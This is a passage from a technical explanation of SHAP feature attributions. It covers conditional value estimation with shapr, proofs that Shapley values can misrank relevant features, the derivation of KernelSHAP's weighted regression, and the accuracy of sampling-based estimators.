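One way to estimate a conditional average is to average the model's outputs over the records that match the input on the kept features. This fails when features take many values. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them matches only the patient's own record. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi observed this with a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten got identical attributions.

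*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) developed better estimates. The R package shapr, which also has a Python version, builds on that work. Jullum and colleagues describe the options below, along with a special one for time series that is omitted here.

| Approach in shapr | How it estimates the conditional average |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Fills in values from training records, with more weight on those that resemble the input on the kept features |
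| Gaussian | Assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution and draws values from it |
| Gaussian copula | Does the same after converting each feature to a normal scale |
| Conditional inference trees | Groups training records by their kept features and draws values from the input's group |
| Variational autoencoder | Trains one neural network to fill in any set of removed features |
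| Categorical | Counts how often each combination of categories occurs |
| Separate regressions | For each coalition, trains a regression to predict the model's output from the kept features |
| Surrogate regression | Trains one such regression for all coalitions, with the mask as an extra input |

The two regression approaches need no fill-ins. They predict the model's output from the kept features alone, and because they minimise squared error, their predictions estimate the conditional average directly. With ten features, separate regressions or trees require 1,022 fitted models, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones, while the autoencoder and the surrogate regression require only one each.

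To choose among these approaches, shapr compares the estimated value of each coalition with the model's actual output and averages the squared differences over many inputs. The true conditional average minimizes this error, so a lower error means a better estimate. The error can only rank the approaches, because nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Errors in the value function may also cancel out in the Shapley values, so the approach with the lowest error may not give the most accurate Shapley values. According to Jullum and colleagues, however, an earlier simulation study found that approaches with lower errors tended to give more accurate Shapley values.

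### When the deciding feature gets zero

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a non-zero value. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Better estimates can't fix this problem, because it occurs with exact Shapley values, even when the features are independent.

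*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example, which I have adapted by renumbering the classes. A classifier puts every applicant with x₁ = 1 in risk class 3. If x₁ is 0, the applicant goes into class 4 when x₂ is 1 and class 0 when x₂ is 0. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common. An applicant with both features equal to 1 is in class 3, and the value of x₁ alone guarantees this.

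| Coalition | Average class | Is class 3 guaranteed? (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 3.5 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **0 and 0.5** | **1 and 0** |

When the value function is the average class, as is usual, x₁ gets an attribution of zero because it raises the average by 0.5 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.5 when it is added second. The irrelevant feature x₂ gets the whole difference between the predicted class, 3, and the base value, 2.5.

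Users normally explain the score of one class, which avoids averaging class numbers, a step that arguably makes little sense. In the example, explaining the score of class 3 gives x₁ a value of 0.5 and x₂ a value of 0, which is the right ranking, but this approach doesn't prevent misrankings in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they also occur for functions whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, with any number of features. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models that predict a quantity, including very smooth ones.

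A better defence, as with the classifier in the previous section, is that the Shapley value only divides the change in the average output. But someone who sees a zero next to x₁ will probably conclude, wrongly, that it played no part in the decision.

In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) now attribute the problem to the value function and keep the Shapley value. Their main alternative, shown in the last column of the table, gives a coalition a value of 1 if its features guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. For models that predict a quantity, any output within a chosen distance of the original counts as the same prediction. They prove that a feature then gets an attribution of zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

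The guarantee has drawbacks. The attributions for a classifier add up to 1, so they can't account for the 20 points of a risk score. A feature that raises the probability of a class from 1 to 99 percent without guaranteeing the class gets no credit for that step. In a model with many inputs, guaranteeing the class may require nearly all of them, which would leave little to distinguish one feature from another. Computing these scores is also NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast in every case), even for some types of classifier whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute.

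Létoffé and colleagues therefore offer sSHAP, a version that needs less computation and uses the probability that the prediction stays the same. It runs the ordinary shap software on a modified model that outputs 1 if the prediction matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. They compared sSHAP with ordinary SHAP on all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and sSHAP did so in none. But sSHAP can give credit to irrelevant features. If a model already outputs only 0 or 1 and the prediction is 1, the modified model is identical to the original, so the scores don't change. The six trees came from an earlier paper that used them to demonstrate SHAP's failures, so the 43 cases are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice.

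## How a weighted regression yields Shapley values

Once someone has chosen a value function, LIME's regression can compute the Shapley values exactly. The fit has to cover all 2^M masks, without a penalty or feature selection, and a mask that keeps s of the M features must have the weight

w(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep s features. These weights are known as the Shapley kernel, which gives KernelSHAP its name.

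Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau showed the game-theoretic form of this result in 1988, before SHAP: the Shapley value solves a least-squares problem of this kind. Lundberg and Lee discovered that work while preparing their own paper and credit it in a footnote. Their contribution was the link with LIME. They had been looking for a version of LIME that would return Shapley values, and reasoned that some choice of weights ought to work because a Shapley value is a difference between two means, and a mean is the least-squares fit of a constant.

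Covert and Lee (2020) note in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the shap software allows a penalty. With a penalty, the coefficients are generally no longer exact Shapley values, even if the fit covers every mask.

### Why the extreme masks weigh most

A regression can tell feature i from feature j only through masks that keep one and remove the other. With four features, the masks that keep feature 1 and remove feature 2 include one of size 1, two of size 2, and one of size 3. For every size to count equally in the comparison, the kernel must give each mask of size 2 half the weight of a mask of size 1 or 3.

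The denominator of the formula does this for any number of features. There are C(M, s) masks of size s, and each of them separates s × (M − s) pairs of features. Dividing by both numbers gives each size the same influence on the comparison between any two features. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) gives an equivalent form of the kernel, which with the scale used here is

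w(s) = 1 / [M × C(M − 2, s − 1)]

There are C(M − 2, s − 1) masks of size s that keep i and remove j. When s is close to 1 or M − 1, there are few such masks, so each one needs a large weight.

For four features, the weights compare with those of LIME's default image kernel as follows.

| Features kept | Number of masks | Shapley kernel, per mask | Shapley kernel, all masks of this size | LIME, per mask |
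|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |

LIME gives a mask less weight the further it is from the original input. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a mask that keeps only one feature gets the same weight as a mask that removes only one. Because the kernel doesn't measure closeness to the input, SHAP's explanations are not local in LIME's sense, although each one explains a single prediction.

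The gap in relative weight between extreme and middling masks grows quickly with the number of features. Lundberg and Lee plot the kernel for 15 features, which have 32,768 masks. With 15 features, a mask that keeps one has 1,716 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. Most of that gap arises because far more masks keep seven features than keep one, since the combined weight of all the one-feature masks is only four times that of all the seven-feature masks.

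On an image with 100 superpixels, masks that keep at most 10 or at least 90 of them account for 59 percent of the Shapley kernel's finite weight. Masks that keep between 35 and 65 account for 12 percent, but LIME's default software draws nearly all its masks from this range.

### Turning infinite weights into constraints

The formula for w(s) divides by zero when a mask keeps nothing or everything. Lundberg and Lee read the result as an infinite weight. Any error on those two masks would then make the total error infinite, so the fit has to match both exactly:

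φ₀ = v(∅)

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = Δ

Here Δ stands for the difference between the model's output on the complete input and the base value. The second line is local accuracy.

Software can handle the infinite weights in several ways. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), the standard implementation solves the constrained problem directly with a Lagrange multiplier, the method used below. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions the cruder option of replacing infinity with a large constant such as one million.

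### Solving the regression

What remains is to choose the attributions that minimize

Σ w(|S|) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ]²

subject to the constraint that all the attributions add up to Δ. The outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and full ones, and the inner sum over the features in S. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, give a derivation in matrix form. The version here follows the same route with less matrix algebra.

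Three totals are needed:

- a is the total weight of the masks that keep feature i.
- b is the total weight of the masks that keep both i and another feature j.
- cᵢ is the sum of w(|S|) × [v(S) − v(∅)] over the masks that keep i.

The weights depend only on how many features a mask keeps, so a is the same for every feature and b is the same for every pair of features.

To build in the constraint, add 2λ(Σ φⱼ − Δ) to the error, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to φᵢ to zero gives one equation for each feature:

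a φᵢ + b × (sum of the other attributions) + λ = cᵢ

The matrix of this system has a everywhere on its diagonal and b everywhere else. Herren and colleagues invert it explicitly, but the constraint offers a shortcut. The other attributions add up to Δ − φᵢ, so

(a − b) φᵢ = cᵢ − (λ + bΔ)

The last bracket is the same for all features. Adding up the M equations and using the constraint once more eliminates it:

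φᵢ = Δ/M + (cᵢ − c̄) / (a − b)

where c̄ is the average of the cⱼ. Each feature starts with an equal share of Δ, then gains or loses according to how the outputs on the masks that keep it compare with the average feature's.

The argument so far works for any weights that depend only on mask size. The Shapley kernel determines the value of a − b, the total weight of the masks that keep i and remove j. There are C(M − 2, s − 1) such masks of size s, each with weight 1/[M × C(M − 2, s − 1)], so each size contributes 1/M. Summing over the M − 1 sizes gives a − b = (M − 1)/M.

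The last step is to collect everything that multiplies the output v(S) of a coalition with s features. It appears in cᵢ only if S contains i, and it appears in c̄ with a factor of s/M in either case. The coefficient of v(S) in φᵢ is therefore

- w(s) × (M − s)/(M − 1) = (s − 1)! (M − s)! / M! if S contains i
- −w(s) × s/(M − 1) = −s! (M − s − 1)! / M! if it does not

The term Δ/M supplies 1/M for the full coalition and −1/M for the empty one, which fits the same pattern. The copies of v(∅) inside cᵢ and c̄ cancel. Now pair each coalition S that lacks i with the coalition S ∪ {i}. Their coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign, so

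φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i

This is the Shapley value.

Van Batenburg gives another full proof, which uses the constraint to eliminate one attribution instead of introducing a multiplier. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) relies on linearity. Both the Shapley formula and the regression are linear in the outputs, so it is enough to check that they agree when one coalition has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0.

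Van Batenburg also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof. They give the empty and full masks a finite weight, solve the regression, and then let the weight grow without limit. This assumes that the solutions approach the solution of the constrained problem, which is not automatic. Van Batenburg suggests that a general theorem about maxima might fill the gap, but a direct argument is enough. Subtracting the equation for feature j from the equation for feature i gives

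φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ w(|R| + 1) × [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ {j})] / (a − b), summed over all coalitions R without i and j

The weight of the empty and full masks doesn't appear here, because neither mask includes one feature while leaving out another. The differences between attributions are therefore right at any finite weight, and only the constant and the total can be wrong. The constrained fit makes no error on the two masks, so its weighted error stays the same as their weight grows. The best fit's weighted error can't be larger than that, so its errors on the two masks must approach zero. The constant then approaches v(∅), and the total approaches Δ.

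The identity is useful in practice because the regression can be run on a sample of masks, with some sampling error. The exact regression still needs the outputs for all 2^M masks, so it saves no work.

### The three-feature example by hand

The model from the comparison with LIME outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and 0 otherwise. Feature 3 has no effect. With three features, the Shapley kernel gives each of the six remaining masks a weight of 1/3, so the regression is unweighted.

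Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so both get the same attribution, t. The base value is 0 and the attributions have to add up to 1, which leaves 1 − 2t for feature 3.

| Features kept | Model's output | Explanation's output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | t | t² |
| 2 | 0 | t | t² |
| 3 | 0 | 1 − 2t | (1 − 2t)² |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2t | (1 − 2t)² |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 − t | (1 − t)² |
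| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 − t | (1 − t)² |

The errors add up to 12t² − 12t + 4, which is smallest at t = 1/2. Features 1 and 2 get 0.5 each and feature 3 gets 0, which matches the Shapley formula.

Even so, the explanation is wrong by 0.5 on four of the six masks. A poor fit therefore doesn't indicate that the attributions are inaccurate. When KernelSHAP uses all the masks, the remaining error only measures how far the model is from being additive. For LIME, by contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed using the quality of the fit to check the explanation.

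The example also shows how much depends on the balance between small and large masks. Let r be the weight of a two-feature mask divided by the combined weight of a two-feature mask and a one-feature mask. Repeating the calculation gives

φ₁ = φ₂ = (1 + r)/3

φ₃ = (1 − 2r)/3

Feature 3 gets an attribution of zero only if r = 1/2. LIME's default kernel has r = 0.76, so the irrelevant feature still got −0.17 when the fit was forced to be exact on the empty and full masks.

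### A wider family of values

Any other weights that depend only on the number of kept features also produce a set of attributions, provided that a − b is positive. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo studied this family in game theory, where its members are called least-square values. The solution φᵢ = Δ/M + (cᵢ − c̄)/(a − b) shows that they all satisfy local accuracy, symmetry and linearity.

Shapley's theorem implies that every member of the family except the Shapley value gives credit or blame to an irrelevant feature in some game, and Young's implies that it also violates consistency. With three or more features, the Shapley kernel is the only set of weights based on coalition size, up to a common factor, that avoids both problems. With two features, there is only one coalition size between empty and full, so its weight makes no difference. For the sickness score, the regression gives fever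 and cough 1 each whatever the weight.

An example with four features shows that the members of the family differ. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and ignores feature 4.

| Weights on the masks | Exact on the empty and full masks? | Features 1, 2 and 3, each | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel | Yes | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal weights | Yes | 0.313 | 0.063 | 1 |
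| LIME's default kernel | Yes | 0.358 | −0.073 | 1 |
| Equal weights | No | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last row is the Banzhaf value, which lies outside the family because its regression lacks the constraint. Adding the constraint divides the missing 0.25 equally among the four features, which gives the second row. This restores local accuracy but assigns a quarter of the correction to a feature that has no effect on the output.

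In *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, Faigle and Grabisch (2018) correct a claim by Ruiz and colleagues that the least-squares problem has a unique solution for any weights. Some choices of weights give many solutions or none. However, the weights can still produce a valid value when a few of them are negative.

Their paper misprints the Shapley weights as C(n − 2, s − 1), where n is the number of players, instead of 1/C(n − 2, s − 1). With four features, the misprinted weights would count a two-feature mask twice as much as a one-feature mask, when it should count half as much. In the example above, they would give feature 4 a value of 0.125.

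Their main theorem is the more general result that every linear rule for dividing a game's value solves some least-squares problem. That direction is almost trivial to prove, because the problem can always be to find the numbers closest to the rule's own answer. Solving a least-squares problem is therefore no reason to prefer a rule. Lundberg and Lee likewise chose the kernel because it reproduces the Shapley value, so the regression is a way to compute SHAP's attributions and doesn't further justify them.

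More recent work extends the regression to attributions that give up local accuracy, such as those WeightedSHAP chooses among. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) multiplies the Shapley kernel by an extra factor for each coalition size. Its proof assumes that this factor hardly changes from one size to the next when there are many features. By the paper's formula, however, the ratio between the factors for neighbouring sizes can fall to 1/16 at the largest coalitions, and nearly full coalitions are among those the kernel weights most heavily.

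An exact version doesn't need the assumption. Suppose a rule gives weight pₛ to a feature's marginal contribution to each coalition of s other features. If the regression gives weight pₛ₋₁ + pₛ to each mask that keeps s features, it produces the correct difference between any two attributions. These sums are proportional to the Shapley kernel for the Shapley value and are all equal for the Banzhaf value. The constraint must then make the attributions add up to the total the rule gives. For the Shapley value that total is Δ, which takes only two evaluations of the value function, but for most other rules it depends on many coalitions and has to be estimated as well.

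## Estimating Shapley values from a sample of masks

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the value of every coalition, and thirty features form about a billion coalitions. The marginal value function adds more computation because it averages the model's output over fill-ins for each coalition. With 100 background records, thirty features require about 100 billion runs of the model. Most software therefore evaluates a few hundred or a few thousand masks and estimates the Shapley values from those.

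### Why exact values are hard in general

No known method avoids this much computation for every model, because exact Shapley values can be used to solve a counting problem that has no known fast algorithm. Suppose the model is a logical formula with M yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 if the inputs satisfy it and 0 otherwise, and each removed input is replaced by a fair coin flip. By local accuracy, the attributions add up to f(x) − E(f), where E(f) is the average output. The exact Shapley values therefore give E(f), and multiplying it by 2^M gives the number of input combinations that satisfy the formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also quickly count the solutions of every puzzle whose answers are quick to check.

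The reverse also holds when the features are independent. The Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all p between 0 and 1. For a given p, the weighted Banzhaf value is the difference between two average outputs. In both, each other feature keeps its original value with probability p and takes a random value otherwise. As p varies, this difference is a polynomial of degree at most M − 1, so computing it at M different values of p determines it. Computing a feature's exact Shapley value therefore requires only 2M average outputs.

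With independent features, Shapley values are easy to compute for exactly the model types whose average output is easy to compute. These include linear models and decision trees, but not neural networks in general. Shapley values are hard to compute even for a rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of yes-or-no features passes a threshold, because computing its average output requires counting the solutions of a knapsack problem. They are also hard to compute for general models when the value function uses a single reference input, though the proof is longer.

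These results concern exact values in the worst case. A random sample of 10,000 inputs is enough to estimate the average of an output between 0 and 1 to within about 0.01, however many features there are. Shapley values are also averages, so they can be estimated by sampling too.

### Exact shortcuts for linear models and trees

For a linear model, the marginal attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), as explained in the section on absent features. This method is called Linear SHAP in the shap library and needs no sampling.

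TreeSHAP does something similar for decision trees by treating each leaf as a small game. Take a single reference input r. Some features on the path to a leaf must have their original values for the model to reach it, and others must have their values from r. If a features must be kept, b must be removed and the leaf's output is c, the leaf gives each of the former

c × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

and each of the latter

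−c × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Adding up the contributions from each leaf gives the Shapley values. In the sickness example, with a symptom-free patient as the reference, the leaf for both symptoms has an output of 2 and contributes 1 to each symptom. The leaf for fever without cough contributes 2.5 to fever and −2.5 to cough, and the leaf for cough without fever contributes −2.5 to fever and 2.5 to cough. The total for each symptom is 1, as before. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and reference inputs instead of with 2^M.

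Another version of TreeSHAP, called path-dependent, uses no reference inputs. When a split depends on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Jullum and colleagues report that this version is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values but is often severely biased. The two versions can therefore give different results for the same forest, even though neither involves sampling.

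### Permutation sampling

For other models, the most direct method is permutation sampling, which averages the marginal contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all M! of them. Each order takes M − 1 new evaluations of the value function, since the empty and full coalitions are the same every time.

The error is easy to calculate for the model that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present and ignores feature 3. In a random order, feature 1 gets a credit of 1 if feature 2 comes earlier and 0 otherwise. This credit has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over n orders has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The standard error is 0.05 with 100 orders and 0.005 with 10,000.

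### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP samples masks instead of orders and uses each one to inform all the attributions at once:

1. Compute the base value v(∅) and the output f(x). Call their difference Δ.
2. Draw a number of features to keep, s, with probability proportional to 1/[s(M − s)].
3. Choose s features at random, with every set of that size equally likely.
4. Evaluate the value function on this mask. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
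5. Fit the attributions by least squares, subject to the constraint that they add up to Δ.

The regression in step 5 needs no weights because step 2 draws masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel. With ten features, 39 percent of the draws keep or remove exactly one feature.

The fit solves the same equations as the exact regression, with sample averages in place of the exact totals. Let Âᵢⱼ be the share of sampled masks that keep both i and j, with Âᵢᵢ the share that keep i, and let b̂ᵢ be the average of zᵢ[v(z) − v(∅)] over the sample. The attributions satisfy

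Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ φⱼ + λ = b̂ᵢ for every feature i, with Σ φⱼ = Δ

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The sample must contain enough different masks for these equations to have a single solution.

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the spread for one feature per tree. KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than permutation sampling to reach similar accuracy, and LIME converged to different values. But they fitted KernelSHAP with a Lasso penalty, which suits a model that ignores 97 of its features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regression.

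### Which properties survive sampling

KernelSHAP can assign credit wrongly when it uses a small sample of masks. Suppose the sample for the same three-feature model contains three masks, which keep only feature 1, only feature 2, and only features 1 and 3. The model outputs 0 on all of them. The attributions must add up to 1, and the best fit gives 0 to feature 1, 0.5 to feature 2 and 0.5 to feature 3. Feature 3 gets half of the credit even though it is irrelevant, and features 1 and 2 get different attributions even though they are interchangeable.

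| Property | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP on sampled masks |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Exact | Exact |
| Null feature gets zero | Exact | Up to sampling error |
| Consistency | Exact if both models use the same orders | Up to sampling error |
| Symmetry | Up to sampling error | Up to sampling error |

Permutation sampling does better because each of its estimates is an average of the feature's marginal contributions. Fisher proved that any fixed weighting of the orders satisfies local accuracy and consistency, and a sample of orders is such a weighting. An auditor who compares two versions of a model should therefore use the same orders for both.

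KernelSHAP's regression imposes local accuracy as a constraint, so the attributions add up to the right total at any sample size. Local accuracy therefore cannot be used to check the estimates, which may still be far from the Shapley values.

### Bias, variance and the rate of convergence

Covert and Lee examined whether KernelSHAP's errors average out over repeated runs. The question is difficult because the same random masks determine both  and b̂. They therefore derived a version that is easier to analyse, in which the exact probabilities replace Â. In the notation of the previous section, this version reduces to

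φᵢ = Δ/M + 2H(ĉᵢ − c̄)

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), ĉᵢ is the average of zᵢv(z) over the sampled masks, and c̄ is the mean of the ĉᵢ. It is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.

The unbiased version is also much noisier than ordinary KernelSHAP. If the model is exactly additive, ordinary KernelSHAP finds the right attributions as soon as the equations have a single solution, but the unbiased version's estimates keep fluctuating because some features appear in more of the sampled masks than others. Adding 100 to every output makes these fluctuations larger, even though it doesn't change the Shapley values.

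In 250 runs on one prediction from census data, Covert and Lee found that almost all of KernelSHAP's error came from variance rather than bias. They then counted how many samples each method needed to reach the same accuracy on 100 predictions from each of four data sets. The table gives the counts as multiples of the best method's count.

| Method | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
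|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased version | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased version, paired masks | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, paired masks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unbiasedness is clearly not worth the trade-off here. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* that KernelSHAP is not strictly unbiased. There is always some chance that the sampled masks are too alike to determine the attributions, which leaves no single estimate to average.

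Covert and Lee had also observed that the variance was inversely proportional to the number of masks, but could not prove it. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that, for large samples, KernelSHAP's errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the error requires four times as many masks. They also derived a formula for the size of the error, which can be estimated from the sampled masks.

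They checked the formula on a model with four features, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each sample size. The formula was already accurate at 256 masks. But four features have only 14 masks besides the empty and full ones, so in practice a user would evaluate all 14 and have no error. The test confirms the algebra but shows little about how large a sample the formula needs with 50 features.

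### Why pairing masks works

In the last row of the table, whenever KernelSHAP draws a mask, it also evaluates the complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask removes. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average.

The constraint explains much of the gain. Set the base value to 0 for simplicity. Since all the attributions add up to Δ, an explanation that gives g for a mask must give Δ − g for its complement. The pair's two errors therefore pull g towards a single target:

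[v(z) + Δ − v(complement of z)] / 2

Suppose two features interact, adding c to the output only when both are present. The interaction contributes c to the target if the mask keeps both features, c/2 if it keeps one and 0 if it keeps neither. Each feature kept therefore adds c/2 to the target, which is its Shapley value. Pairing makes the interaction additive, so a linear fit can match it exactly.

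Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact for a model with no interactions among three or more features, once the equations have a single solution. Mayer and Wüthrich prove this and note that M − 1 suitable masks and their complements are enough. In the three-mask example, adding the missing complement, which keeps features 2 and 3, changes the attributions from 0, 0.5 and 0.5 to the correct 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

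Interactions among three features still cause errors, but smaller ones. If three features add c to the model's output only when all are present, each has a Shapley value of c/3. On a given mask, the exact explanation then differs from the model's output by up to 2c/3 without pairing, but from the target by at most c/6 with pairing.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove a more general result in *PolySHAP*. PolySHAP fits a polynomial in the mask instead of a linear function, so it can include a term for each pair or triple of features. It then divides each term's coefficient equally among its features, much as the uniqueness proof split the −8 between fever and cough. If the masks come in complementary pairs and there are enough of them to fit all the pair terms, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with those terms. This holds for every value function, so KernelSHAP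 with paired masks accounts for all two-feature interactions without fitting the pair terms.

Permutation sampling has its own form of pairing, which follows each order with its reverse. If feature 2 comes before feature 1 in one order, it comes after feature 1 in the other, so in the three-feature example every pair of orders gives feature 1 exactly 0.5. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one such pair is enough to give exact Shapley values for any model without interactions among three or more features. The shap library's manual had already stated this, but they found no published proof.

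If the features fall into groups that do not interact with each other, a single order of the features provably gives each group the right total, which KernelSHAP does not guarantee. In an example with five features, the first two interacted only with each other, while the other three had more complicated interactions. One pair of orders gave the first two their exact values, −0.815 and −0.183, whereas KernelSHAP with 100 pairs of masks gave the first feature −0.859. One pair of orders was far from enough for the other three, giving the fourth feature 1.48 instead of 0.60.

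In a test with ten features, a pair of orders in permutation sampling gave a more precise estimate than a pair of masks in KernelSHAP, but took about ten times as many evaluations. For the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was more accurate. Permutation sampling is still attractive when a user mainly wants irrelevant features to get exactly zero.

### Better choices of masks and weights

KernelSHAP can sample masks from a distribution other than the Shapley kernel if it corrects for the difference with weights in the regression. Musco and Witter proposed sampling masks in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how much each mask can influence the fit. The leverage score of a mask that keeps s of M features is 1/C(M, s), so their method samples each value of s equally often and weights each mask in proportion to 1/[s(M − s)]. The original LIME paper drew its masks in nearly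 the same way, though for a different purpose.

With 100 features, only 20 percent of these masks keep at most 10 or at least 90 features, compared with 59 percent under the Shapley kernel. The method therefore draws a larger share of its samples from medium-sized coalitions, where there are far more different masks to cover.

It also comes with a guarantee, which Fumagalli and colleagues restate. A sample of the order of

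M log(M/δ) + M/(εδ)

masks is enough for the fit's weighted error over all masks to be at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algebra of the previous section turns this into a bound on the attributions themselves. If R is the weighted error of the exact Shapley fit, the squared errors of the attributions add up to at most εRM/(M − 1). In the three-feature example, R is 1/3 and the bound is ε/2. The guarantee is therefore strong for models that are nearly additive and weak for models with large interactions. It also leaves out a constant factor, so it can't tell a user how many masks to draw.

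*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how many masks are needed before the simple large-sample formula for the error can be trusted. With n features, on the order of n log⁴ n masks suffice for KernelSHAP and n log² n for the leverage version. For 100 features, these expressions come to about 45,000 and 2,100, again without the constant factors. The results assume bounded outputs and a small ridge penalty. They do not guarantee any particular accuracy at those sample sizes, and because both mask counts are upper bounds, they do not prove that KernelSHAP needs more masks than the leverage version.

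Another source of error is the weight of repeated masks. In software that counts how often it drew each mask, two masks of the same size can get different weights by chance, although their kernel weights are equal. Evaluating a mask twice also gives no new information if the value function always returns the same number. Jullum and colleagues describe a correction by Olsen and Jullum, which uses each distinct mask once with a weight proportional to

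p / [1 − (1 − p)^L]

where p is the probability of drawing the mask and L is the number of draws. The denominator is the chance that the mask appears in the sample at all. Suppose there are ten features and 100 draws. The kernel gives a one-feature mask 70 times the weight of a five-feature mask, but after the correction the ratio is only 2.2, because each five-feature mask in the sample has to represent many others that were never drawn. Combined with pairing, the correction matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5 to 50 percent of the coalitions.

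The shap library also reduces chance differences by including every mask of a given size if a random sample would be expected to cover them all. It draws masks at random only from the remaining sizes.

### Sampling only what a simpler model misses

Several recent estimators rely on the linearity of the Shapley value. Suppose a simple function h of the mask approximates the model's output v and has Shapley values that are easy to compute. The Shapley values of v equal those of h plus those of v − h. Only the v − h term has to be estimated by sampling, and if h is close to v, that term and its sampling error are both small.

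Liu and colleagues show that many estimators closely follow this pattern, even when nobody chose an h explicitly. For KernelSHAP, h is the best linear fit, so the error depends on how far the model is from additive. For the unbiased version, h is zero, so the error depends on the size of the outputs. This difference explains the large gaps in Covert and Lee's table.

One way to improve on KernelSHAP is to use a richer h, as PolySHAP does. Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 prediction tasks with between 8 and 101 features, explaining 30 inputs for each task with up to 20,000 masks. With paired masks, adding three-feature terms gave the lowest error on five of the tabular tasks. The gains were modest with 60 or more features because the number of terms grows quickly. An h that includes all pairs and triples has 469 coefficients for 14 features but 171,801 for 101.

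The closest competitor was RegressionMSR, which uses boosted decision trees as h. It had an advantage in this test because the tabular models being explained were themselves forests, and it did poorly on one of the synthetic tasks.

Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, chooses both h and the sampling distribution to minimise the estimated error. It uses 20 percent of the budget on a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes that h matches badly, then draws more masks of those sizes. In six tests on real data, a version with a simple h had the lowest error over most of the budget range. Its lead over RegressionMSR was small on the three tabular feature-attribution tasks, where a nearly additive h already explained most of the variation.

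*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed to save time instead. It solves the regression on small batches of masks, blends each result with the running estimate, and adds a penalty to keep the updates stable.

| Data | KernelSHAP | SIM-Shapley | Correlation between their attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 12.6 s | 8.5 s | 0.96 |
| German credit | 3.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.98 |
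| Bank marketing | 7.5 s | 1.7 s | 0.98 |
| Airbnb prices | 3.2 s | 1.8 s | 0.91 |

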